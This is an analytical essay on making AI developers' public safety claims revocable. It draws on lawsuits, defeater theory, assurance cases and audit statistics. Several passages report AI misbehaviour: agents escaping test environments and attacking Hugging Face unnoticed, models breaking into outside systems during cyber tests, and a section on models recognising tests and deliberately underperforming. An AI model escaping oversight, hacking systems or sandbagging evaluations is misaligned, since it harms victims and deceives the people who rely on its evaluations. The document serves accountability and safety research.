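Suppose OpenAI had instead promised to withdraw its claim of constant oversight if any agent reached the open internet from a test environment and went unnoticed for more than an hour. According to Bonta, that condition had been met before Hugging Face was attacked. But OpenAI's own monitoring had missed the escape, so nobody there would have known to withdraw the claim. A condition like this therefore has to count reports from outsiders, including victims. Even Bonta, who can issue subpoenas, says he received little more than public information,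 blog posts and redacted messages, so the rule would need to give an outside checker access from the start.

### Other suits, and the FTC's demands

Private groups are trying a similar approach. In November 2026 four of them, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX over incidents in which AI models had acted outside human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders rather than penalties. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but the law doesn't mention court orders under other laws. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the groups must show that they lost money or property. They may be able to, because California's Supreme Court has counted staff time that an organisation diverted to fighting a practice as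 such a loss.

Other states have sued OpenAI over what it told ordinary users. Florida sued first, in June 2026. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. Eight more states sued in October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases assisted suicide or violence. Their legal theory is deception, as the title of the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans* shows. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

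These allegations concern harm to one person at a time, which SB 53 doesn't cover, so the states are relying on older laws. If the cases reach trial, the courts will have to decide what OpenAI's general safety assurances meant to a parent, much as Judge Kumar had to decide what "fully driverless" meant to an investor.

The FTC is also looking at safety statements. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the agency had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could be costly and force changes to how it designs its models. A subpoena isn't an accusation, and the FTC may find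 nothing unlawful.

### The free-speech objection

American companies can object that laws like these violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In a lawsuit filed in December 2025, the AI company xAI made this argument against another California law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish documentation about their training data. xAI said that the law compelled it to speak, was too vague, and took its trade secrets without compensation. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued, reasoning in part that it required xAI to disclose facts about its data, not opinions. The ruling was preliminary, and a higher court might disagree.

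The distinction between facts and opinions comes from earlier cases. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are more sceptical of laws that make a company give its view on a disputed question. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court covering California blocked a rule requiring online businesses to report how their products might harm children, because the rule forced them to offer opinions on a contested subject.

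SB 53's risk summaries fall between the two. They look like the reports in *NetChoice* because it is disputed whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. But each developer chooses its own thresholds and summarises assessments it has carried out, and the results of a test are facts. The First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech, so the ban on misleading statements is easier to defend for product pages and system cards than for an executive's essay on the future of AI, which is closer to political speech. *What SB 53, California's New AI Law, Does* raises the worry that the ban will lead companies to say less about catastrophic risk.

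A revocation rule would be easier to defend legally if companies could choose whether to make a claim and which conditions to attach, because the state would only be holding them to their own terms. Even a compulsory notice to customers could probably survive a legal challenge if it stated only facts. For example, the hospital vendor might have to write that pharmacists found 41 summaries with missing medicines in May's sample of 1,000, and that it had promised to withdraw its 2% claim if they found more than 30. An order to announce that its product is "unsafe" would be much easier to challenge, because the vendor could reasonably disagree.

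## Defeaters: what would undermine a safety argument

If pharmacists find 41 faulty summaries in a sample of 1,000, the hospital vendor has a reason to think its 2% claim is false. Suppose they find 15, but later realise the summaries came from last year's version of the software. The claim may still be true of the current version, but the audit no longer supports it. Both discoveries are defeaters. To tie a claim to its defeaters, a company must be able to name them in advance.

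### Rebutting and undercutting defeaters

The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and may reasonably conclude that all swans are white. If she then sees a black swan in Australia, she has to retract the conclusion, even though she was right about every earlier swan. A deductive proof is different, because nobody can reject its conclusion without also rejecting a premise. Safety arguments that rest on testing are like the argument about swans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits Pollock with turning an earlier philosopher's idea into a theory with two kinds of defeater.

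A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. If the conclusion is that all swans are white, a black swan is a rebutting defeater, and so is the word of Herbert, an ornithologist who says that some are not. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. If a reliable friend says that Herbert is incompetent, we should stop relying on Herbert, but we have learned nothing about the color of swans.

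Suppose a developer says its chatbot won't explain how to build a bomb, citing its refusal of all 2,000 test requests. If a journalist gets the instructions by asking in Welsh, that is a rebutting defeater, because it shows the claim is false. An engineer who discovers that the 2,000 requests were in the chatbot's training data has found an undercutting defeater. The chatbot may have memorised those refusals, so the test is weak evidence of how it would answer a new request.

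A claim has standing only because of its evidence, so an undercutting defeater matters even when, as companies often respond, nobody has shown the claim to be false. American advertising law similarly prohibits claims that lack a reasonable basis, even if they are true. Workado's 98% accuracy figure had defeaters of both kinds, because the tests behind it used the wrong sort of text and the tool did much worse on other text. When a company retracts a claim, it should tell customers whether the claim is false or just no longer supported, because the two call for different responses.

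A defeater can itself be defeated. If an outside laboratory reports that it broke the chatbot's safeguards, and then finds that it had tested another company's model, the original claim regains its support. A revocation rule should therefore say how a claim can be restored. Sometimes two arguments defeat each other. In Pollock's example, one reliable person says it is raining and another says it isn't. Pollock would believe neither until we know more. By the same reasoning, if two equally credible evaluators disagree about a safety claim, the company should suspend the claim rather than choose the evaluator it prefers.

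Pollock also points out how often we assume that things have stayed the same. Someone who checks whether two clock towers agree by looking at one and then the other assumes that the first clock hasn't jumped in the meantime. That assumption is safe for a few seconds, but a company that advertises January's test results in September is making it over eight months.

### Counting the doubts that remain

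Engineers adapted these ideas to safety arguments. In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein build on Francis Bacon's view that a claim earns confidence only as people remove the reasons to doubt it. In this approach, a successful test adds no confidence until someone says which doubt it removes. They also treat reasons to doubt the evidence itself as a separate kind, called undermining defeaters, such as a faulty log that recorded failures as successes.

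They illustrate the method with the keypad of a medical device. The claim is that the markings on the keys are unambiguous. The evidence is that experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and that logs of people using the keypad show no errors. There are six reasons for doubt:

- The experts reviewed an older design (removed).
- The review was poorly conducted (removed).
- The logs were inaccurate (removed).
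- There were too few trials to expose every ambiguity (removed).
- The people in the trials weren't typical users (remains).
- They used the device in untypical conditions (remains).

Goodenough and his co-authors write the result as 4|6, read as "four out of six". The score isn't a probability, so it doesn't mean that the claim has a 67% chance of being true. A score of 0|6 would mean that nobody had removed any of the doubts, not that the claim was certainly false. The doubts also differ in importance, and the score depends on how finely someone divides them. Suppose "poorly conducted" is one of the four doubts the engineers removed. If they had split it into three doubts, about the choice of experts, the time allowed and the written procedure, and removed all three, the score would be 6|8, or 75% if misread as a probability, although nobody would have learned anything new.

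A company could exploit this by listing trivial doubts and removing them. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and proposes recording why each defeater is on the list, what it assumes and how much damage it could do. It considers these records especially important when someone dismisses a defeater, because they let reviewers check the reasoning. Goodenough and colleagues are themselves more interested in the doubts that remain than in the total. In a public claim, the two remaining doubts about the keypad would also be more useful to a hospital than the score.

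### How Assurance 2.0 settles a doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have worked on safety-critical systems for decades, developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. Its manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), makes a systematic search for defeaters a main element of the method. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, since the people who write a safety case usually want the system to pass.

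*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle doubts about a safety argument. A reviewer attaches each doubt to the part of the argument it concerns, and someone investigates. If the doubt is correct, the developers must change the argument and perhaps the system. If it is correct but minor, they can instead accept it as a residual risk and explain why. If it is mistaken, they can keep it on file with an explanation of why it is wrong, for later reviewers who have the same doubt. Until the doubt is settled, that part of the argument counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim.

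A safety claim can be unsupported and still be true. Suppose a developer argues that a model cannot attack a bank because it has no internet access. If the model turns out to have access, the argument fails, but the model may still be too weak to attack a bank. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the difference between "unsupported" and "false" disappears if the top claim is that the argument *establishes* the system's safety, because an unsupported argument establishes nothing. Public safety claims are similar, since a company that makes a factual claim implies that it has good grounds for it.

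A revocation rule would need to require some evidence for a doubt before suspending a public claim, because otherwise competitors could suspend each other's claims at will. It would also have to keep some defeaters active for longer than Assurance 2.0 does, since in that method they matter mainly while people are writing or assessing the case. A doubt that was mistaken at that time may later become correct. In the keypad example, the experts reviewed the current design, so their review will be out of date as soon as the manufacturer moves a key. One way to draft revocation conditions would be to identify which doubts were dismissed because of facts that could change.

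The aim of Assurance 2.0 is an "indefeasible" argument. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, define this as one for which we can't conceive of any new information that would change our judgment. That is a demanding standard. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied the method to part of an argument about cyberattacks. The part had seven components, all of which had to hold. If they are independent and each has probability *p*, the probability that all seven hold is *p*^7. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, we need

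*p*^7 = 0.95, which gives *p* ≈ 0.993

To be 95% sure of a conclusion that depends on seven independent components, we must be 99.3% sure of each one. If we are only 95% sure of each, our confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%, and a full safety case has far more than seven components. The problem is less severe when a developer has several separate arguments for the same claim, because one can fail without undermining the others.

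### A worked example: "this model cannot give material help with a serious cyberattack"

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, this claim would be hard to believe about the strongest models, but a company might still make it about a small model that answers bank customers' questions. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how to argue for it. The first step is to specify who might attack, how, and what the target is. In one example, a person without technical skills uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The model gives that person significant help if it makes them as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real attack, and compares the model's results with an apprentice's.

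An invented version of the argument might look like this:

- Claim: with the model's help, an untrained person would still be less effective than an apprentice at attacking critical infrastructure.
- Evidence: the model solved 3 of 40 hacking puzzles, and apprentices solved 15 on average. In a trial, 50 untrained people with the model did no better than 50 without it.
- Test effort: the testers got the model to do as well as any attacker could.
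- Representative tasks: a model that fails the puzzles would also fail to help with a real attack.
- Unchanged tools: the model on sale has the same tools and instructions as the one tested.

The last three are assumptions, and the evidence means little unless they hold. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examine the assumptions behind AI evaluations and consider many poorly justified. They explain that a test task is a good substitute only if a model must be able to do the task to cause the real harm. If the model could cause the harm another way, failing the task proves little. They also ask whether testers have thought of every route to harm and brought out everything the model can do.

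They think such assumptions may be defensible when the danger comes from human attackers. The developer can give its testers advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse. The assumptions are much harder to defend when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it may find methods that no human would consider.

The trial in the example shows how easily test effort can fall short. If 10% of untrained people would succeed without the model and 20% with it, a trial with 50 people in each group would fail to detect the doubling about seven times out of ten.

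Here are eight defeaters for the claim, with a note on whether anyone could observe them once the model is on sale:

| Defeater | Kind | Observable after release? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators find that the model gave an untrained attacker essential help | Rebutting | Partly, because victims may keep quiet and attackers may hide which model they used |
| Outside testers beat the apprentices' score with better prompts or software | Rebutting | Yes, if the company lets outsiders test the model and publish |
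| The company gives the model a new tool, such as a web browser | Undercutting | Yes, immediately |
| Attackers retrain the model on their own hacking data | Undercutting | Partly, if they do it on the company's servers |
| The scoring software marked successful attempts as failures | Undermining | Yes, if the company kept the test logs |
| Real attacks depend on skills the puzzles didn't test, such as writing convincing emails | Undercutting | Partly, because it would take a new study |
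| The testers gave up early because of a deadline | Undercutting | No, unless an auditor or employee reveals it |
| The model recognised the tests and held back | Undercutting | No, or only by luck |

Three of the eight defeaters could easily become revocation conditions, and three more could with some work on monitoring or research. The other two are hard to observe, but either could make the whole evaluation worthless.

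Goemans and colleagues list eight defeaters, some of which overlap with these. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate how likely each was, using fifty copies of a language model playing experts such as economists and futurists. The estimates were 73% that attackers' own datasets would undermine the evaluation, 69% that serious attacks would stay undisclosed, and 19% that the model would scheme to get round its training. Ten runs gave similar answers, but this mostly shows that the same model tends to repeat itself. The estimates also apply to a template that nobody had yet tried to strengthen.

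Another defeater on that list concerns whether the developer would withdraw the model. Barrett and colleagues' version of the argument includes a promise to take the model offline within a day of the safety claim becoming false. The panel saw a 67% chance that developers' incentives would work against a shutdown. A successful drill wouldn't show that a company would follow its emergency procedure when doing so costs money. Withdrawing a claim costs much less than taking down a model, so a promise to withdraw the claim is easier to believe.

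Barnett and Thiergart, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them and submit them to outside experts. They think development should stop if the justification is inadequate. A company could adopt the list of assumptions with a milder penalty, withdrawing any claim whose assumptions it can no longer defend.

### What safety engineers dislike about AI safety cases

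Safety engineers have criticised the way AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that researchers begin most of these cases after the developer has built the model, and then argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, and that tests are only one part of the argument.

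The criticism helps explain why defeaters for AI are so hard to list. When engineers know why a system is safe, they also know what would make it unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which can't explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material, so the main thing to watch for is a change of fuel. A test in which a model fails to do something dangerous doesn't explain why it failed, so nobody can say which changes would matter.

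Feakins and colleagues also criticise the template by Goemans and colleagues for giving evidence but no argument for its claim that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. This is fair, though Barrett and colleagues had already filled in part of the missing argument. Goemans and colleagues admit that some of the template's claims could turn out to be false. Lee and colleagues add that evaluators often have no agreed right answers to test against. They may compare an AI system with existing people or systems that nobody ever certified, and then showing that it is no worse than current practice is reassuring only to the extent that current practice is safe.

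In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues argue that frontier safety cases concentrate too much on the model and too little on where people will use it. A bank's chatbot and a hospital's may run on the same model but have different defeaters, so a deployer can't simply copy the developer's list. They also concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. A review of the 2006 loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Habli co-wrote both critiques, and both promote methods that safety researchers at York use, so they aren't independent of each other. But the lack of evidence also weakens the case for those methods and for published lists of defeaters.

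### The defeaters nobody listed

The most serious defeaters may be the ones nobody has listed. In aviation, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to build what the safety requirements specified. The failures came from requirements that didn't cover every hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the requirements didn't properly address the failure of a single sensor. If aircraft engineers miss hazards after decades of experience, AI developers will miss some too.

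Monitoring after release only partly solves the problem. Goemans and colleagues propose watching for new kinds of attack, because nobody can test a model for an attack that hasn't been invented. But Barrett and colleagues observe that we can't be confident a monitor will detect something nobody has seen before, and we can't estimate the risk if it doesn't. They suggest relying more on the ability to recover from harm.

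A company can name a failure without knowing its cause. The hospital vendor's condition counts missing medicines, whether the cause is a software bug, an unfamiliar drug name or something nobody has thought of. For any claim specific enough to test, the company can list at least one defeater, namely evidence that the claim is false. Relying on observed failures works well when they are frequent, visible and individually small, but badly for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where the first visible failure could be a catastrophe. For claims about those risks, the company needs to list earlier signs, such as an outside tester's success or an attack that someone stopped in time.

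More people can also help to list defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a team first imagine that its safety case has failed and ask for the most likely reason, then have colleagues outside the team attack the argument, followed by outsiders. They cite a case in which outside reviewers of a missile-defence system discovered a risk of accidental launch. One reviewer attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no bias towards confirming that the system was safe. *CoDefeater* (2024) explores using language models to suggest defeaters. Models could supply ideas with little effort, but a model that learned from the same literature as the safety team may well miss the same things.

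Another option is to make a claim that fewer things can defeat. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, prefer to surround the AI with a simpler, well-understood system that checks what it does. The bank could claim that its chatbot can't move money because the payment system rejects every request from it. This claim doesn't depend on what the model has learned, and most of its defeaters are ordinary faults that security engineers know how to look for. But this kind of guard can't support a claim about what people do with a chatbot's advice.

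An incomplete list of defeaters is still better than none, provided readers know that it is incomplete. By listing an event, the company commits in advance to treating it as a defeater, rather than deciding after it happens whether it matters. A company could also add a general condition for problems that nobody foresaw, like the one in the EU's code of practice.

### If the model behaves differently when tested

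A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly would defeat the evidence without leaving any obvious trace. Bloomfield and colleagues discuss a measure of evidence that shows how much damage this could do. Let *C* be the claim that the model can't help with an attack, and *E* the evidence that it failed the tests. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio

P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

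which compares how likely the failures are if the model really can't help with how likely they are if it can. (The measure itself is the logarithm of this ratio.) Suppose an incapable model would fail 99% of the time, and a capable one only 5% of the time, through bad luck or poor prompting. The ratio is about 20, so someone who began with even odds should end up about 95% sure of the claim.

If there is a one-in-five chance that a capable model would hide its ability, the probability that a capable model fails the tests rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%. The ratio falls to about 4, and confidence in the claim falls to about 80%. If a capable model would certainly hide its ability, the ratio is about 1 and the tests provide no evidence. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model would fail those too.

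Developers can retrain a copy of the model to do as well as possible on similar tasks, which should make it harder for the model to hold back. They can also compare its test results with its performance in real use, and treat an unexplained gap as a revocation condition. They could also commit to suspending the claim if anyone catches a closely related model underperforming on purpose. A small model is less likely than a frontier model to be able to recognise a test and plan around it, so the evidence is weakest for the models that matter most. Barnett and Thiergart don't see how a developer could currently show that it has brought out everything a model could do on its own.

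A developer that can't rule out this defeater should change the claim. "The model cannot help with a serious cyberattack" could become "the model solved 3 of 40 puzzles after six weeks of attempts by specialists". The new statement would still be true even if the model had held back. It is less reassuring, but the company can list its main defeaters, such as a scoring error or a mistake about which version was tested, and an outsider can check them.

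## Choosing revocation conditions and checking them

A list of defeaters doesn't tell an outsider what to measure. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers customers' questions about medicines, and claims that at most 1% of its answers contain an error that could harm someone. One defeater is that the company supplying the underlying model updates it and the answers get worse. To turn this into a revocation condition, the chain has to make five choices:

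- Indicator: the number of answers in a random sample that contain a harmful error.
- Threshold: 11 or more in a sample of 1,000.
- Data source: the complete log of a month's answers. Complaints would miss customers who never learn that the advice was bad.
- Checker: pharmacists from an outside firm, who draw the sample themselves.
- Deadline: ten days after the end of the month.

One bad choice can make the other four useless. If the chain's own staff picked the 1,000 answers, they could pick easy ones. Without a deadline, a bad count could stay unpublished in a draft report for a year.

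### Safety performance indicators in UL 4600

Makers of self-driving cars already have a method for choosing and checking such conditions. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, calls for a safety case and "safety performance indicators", each of which is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Suppose a manufacturer argues that its car avoids pedestrians because the sensors detect them in time. Engineers can go through recorded drives, count how often the car detected a pedestrian late, and set a maximum per million miles. If the fleet exceeds the maximum, the claim about detection is false as written, even if nobody has been hurt. Because late detections are far more common than injuries, counting them shows sooner whether the claim holds.

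Many companies collect safety figures without tying them to a claim. Two Cruise executives allegedly received monthly reports on how often remote staff stepped in, but Cruise had no rate at which they had to stop saying "Level 4".

UL 4600 requires a manufacturer whose fleet exceeds a threshold to find out why and fix the car or the safety argument. The manufacturer chooses its own indicators and thresholds, and it doesn't have to tell the public when the fleet exceeds a threshold. A revocation rule would add an outside checker and a public consequence.

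### Events, thresholds, expiry dates and missing measurements

| Trigger | Example for the chatbot | Best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | The supplier installs a new model | Changes that someone can see at once | People argue about whether a change was big enough to count |
| Threshold | 11 harmful errors in 1,000 answers | Gradual decline, whatever the cause | Chance alone moves the count |
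| Expiry date | The claim ends after 12 months unless the company renews it | Defeaters that nobody listed or can observe | It also ends claims that are still true |
| Missing measurement | The auditor has published no result by the tenth of the month | Broken monitoring and withheld records | An innocent delay can cost the company its claim |

An event trigger works best when it leaves little to interpret. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, the developer must write a new case after further training that uses more than 10% of the computing power used in the original training. An auditor could check that from the company's computing records, whereas a trigger such as "a material change to the model" would be open to dispute.

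The right expiry date depends on how fast the evidence goes out of date. A claim about a chatbot's error rate might reasonably stand for a year if someone audits the rate monthly. A year would be too long for a claim about hacking ability, since the best models went from beating a weakly defended test network to beating a hardened one between April and November 2026. But very short periods can lead to rushed work, which Anthropic once sought to avoid by extending its testing interval from three months to six.

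A missing measurement should count as a failure, as a lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters shows. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's disclosure that these filters did not run on its human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Anyone counting dangerous requests in the logs would have found none from these platforms and might have taken that as evidence of safety.

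Anthropic later had a model reread every message people sent in those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. So the harm may have been small, but for eleven months the company had no way of knowing that. A checker could have caught the gap by comparing the number of log entries with the number of exchanges. A harmless daily test request that the filter should block and record would also have revealed it.

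### Machine-readable safety assertions

Software companies can automate some of these triggers. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Zhao's paper from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), proposes writing each safety claim as a record that software can read. The record contains an identifier for the property, a description in words, the metric, the measured value, the evidence, and the context in which the value holds. The evidence includes a cryptographic hash of the model or dataset, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, so a test result can't carry over unnoticed from one version to the next.

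Records can depend on each other. In Zhao's example, the claim that a chatbot is "truthful" is valid only if its source documents have a certificate of accuracy and its search component finds the right document more than 90% of the time. When a developer tries to release a new version, software checks all the records against the company's policy and blocks the release if any record fails. After release, a monitoring service checks a sample of 1,000 live answers. Under the policy, factual errors must stay below 3%. In the example, the error rate rises from 2% to 5%, so the system alerts an engineer. It also reinstalls the previous version because the rate is above 4%.

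The numbers in this proof of concept are illustrative, but they show how much depends on the quality of each measurement. If the automated fact-checker wrongly flags 1% of correct answers, a true error rate of 2% will show up as almost 3%, and about half of the samples will set off the alarm. Combining records can also hide how accurate the sources are for the questions customers ask. Zhao merges 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 newer ones that are 80% accurate and records an accuracy of 92%. But if 60% of customers' questions concern the newer documents, the sources they rely on are only 86% accurate on average.

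Zhao concedes that the method suits claims with clear numbers and suggests signed expert approvals for the rest. A deployer that uses a developer's model over the internet can't compute the model's hash, so it would have to rely on the developer to report changes. The system also acts only on the software, so a company could reinstall last month's version while still advertising this month's error rate on its website. A simple fix would be to have the product page draw the claim from the same database and stop displaying it when the record fails.

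### What an audit of 1,000 cases can detect

The pharmacy chain's threshold of 11 looks natural, because 1% of 1,000 is 10. Whether it is a good threshold depends on how much the count varies by chance. Let *p* be the true rate of harmful errors, so that the expected number in the sample is *λ* = 1,000*p*. If errors are rare and independent, the count roughly follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of 11 or more is

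P(revocation) = 1 − Σ e^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!, summing over *k* = 0 to 10

Here is that chance in any one month, with two higher thresholds for comparison:

| True error rate | 11 or more | 16 or more | 21 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 42% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| 1.5% | 88% | 43% | 8% |
| 2% | 99% | 84% | 44% |

With a threshold of 11 and monthly audits, a chatbot that makes harmful errors exactly 1% of the time meets the company's claim, but the claim is revoked in 42% of months and almost certainly within a year. Even at half that error rate, the claim is revoked in about 15% of years. In effect, a company that claims "at most 1%" under this rule needs a true rate of about 0.5%.

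Raising the threshold protects the honest company but exposes its customers to more harmful errors if the error rate rises. Suppose the chatbot gives 100,000 answers a month and an update pushes the true rate to 2%, which means 1,000 more harmful errors a month than the company promised. With a threshold of 11, the first audit nearly always catches this. With a threshold of 21, the first failed audit comes after 2.3 months on average, by which time customers have received about 2,300 excess errors. At that same threshold, a chatbot with a true rate of 1% would lose its claim about once in 50 years. A threshold of 16 is a reasonable compromise for detecting a doubling of the error rate, but more than half of audits would miss a rise to 1.5%.

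A larger sample can reduce both false alarms and missed problems. With 4,000 answers and a threshold of 51, the 1% chatbot still fails in about 5% of months, but the chance of catching a 1.5% rate rises from 43% to 89%. But reading the answers, at five minutes each, takes 333 hours a month instead of 83.

Drawing a second sample only when the first one fails takes less work. If the company loses its claim only when two samples of 1,000 from the same month each contain 11 or more errors, the 0.5% chatbot loses its claim in about 0.2% of years, and the 2% chatbot still loses it in 98% of months. The share of months in which the 1% chatbot loses its claim falls from 42% to 17%.

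These calculations assume that errors are independent. If one faulty paragraph in the chatbot's instructions always produces five bad answers in the sample, the errors come in groups of five, and three groups are enough to reach 11. The chatbot with a 0.5% error rate would then fail a single audit in 8% of months rather than 1.4%, and the one with a 2% error rate would fail in only 76% rather than 99%. Reviewers also miss some errors, and the auditor can estimate how many by planting known errors among the answers.

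### When a model is safe because it can't do something

Frontier developers often claim that their models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, which no monthly count of errors can test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out part of its argument as numbered claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. The report lists several limitations, including that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes and that they might change suddenly as models grow.

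Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

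If they are right, a more capable model could make the claim of low risk false even if every safeguard kept working. A new capability is therefore the natural condition for revoking such a claim. Anthropic had already raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how abruptly a capability can appear. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated company network that the institute built with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The network had taken five months to build, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically solved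 it in about 15 hours for $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

Twelve successes in twelve attempts mean, with 95% confidence, that the model's true success rate is above 78%. Likewise, a model that failed all twelve attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 22%. A claim that a model "cannot" break into such a network should therefore be revoked as soon as any competent tester gets the model to break in once, without waiting for an average success rate.

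A company could contest the AISI result because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. The missing safeguards matter a great deal to a claim about the product on sale, but not to a claim about what the model can do. A condition should state which kind of claim it covers and whether a test against an undefended network counts.

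The jump from no successes to all successes also came between one model and its successors, so monitoring the old model would have given no warning. The developer has to test the condition on each new model before release. OpenAI seems to have done this, since it rated GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber capability "Critical" at launch, about two weeks before AISI published.

A test eventually becomes too easy to support any claim about what a model can't do. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the tasks could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of general trends and a little extra evidence from Anthropic. Under a revocation rule, a test that no longer sets a limit should count as a missing measurement.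 The company would then need a harder test or a different claim.

Even a threshold that everyone has agreed on can be hard to apply. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If revocation required proof of the crossing, the safety claim would stand in a case like this. For severe risks, it would be safer to suspend the claim as soon as the checker can't rule out a crossing.

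### Who is in a position to notice

The company usually has the most data and sees it first, but it can still miss failures. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR, and discovered a fourth incident in them, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. If it had not been preparing material for an outside group, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the fourth incident.

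Given that history, a deadline of five days from discovery would have left a claim of "no such incidents" standing for seven months after it became false. An auditor should record both when the failure happened and when someone noticed it, so readers can judge how well the monitoring works.

Outside evaluators can catch what a company misses if they have access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and promised that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence and shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

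Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The concern about independence is a good reason to have more than one evaluator. The objection about authority is weaker under a revocation rule that counts a missing measurement as a failure, because a company that sends its evaluator away then loses the safety claim. The company could still do so if it expected the evaluator's findings to be more embarrassing than losing the claim.

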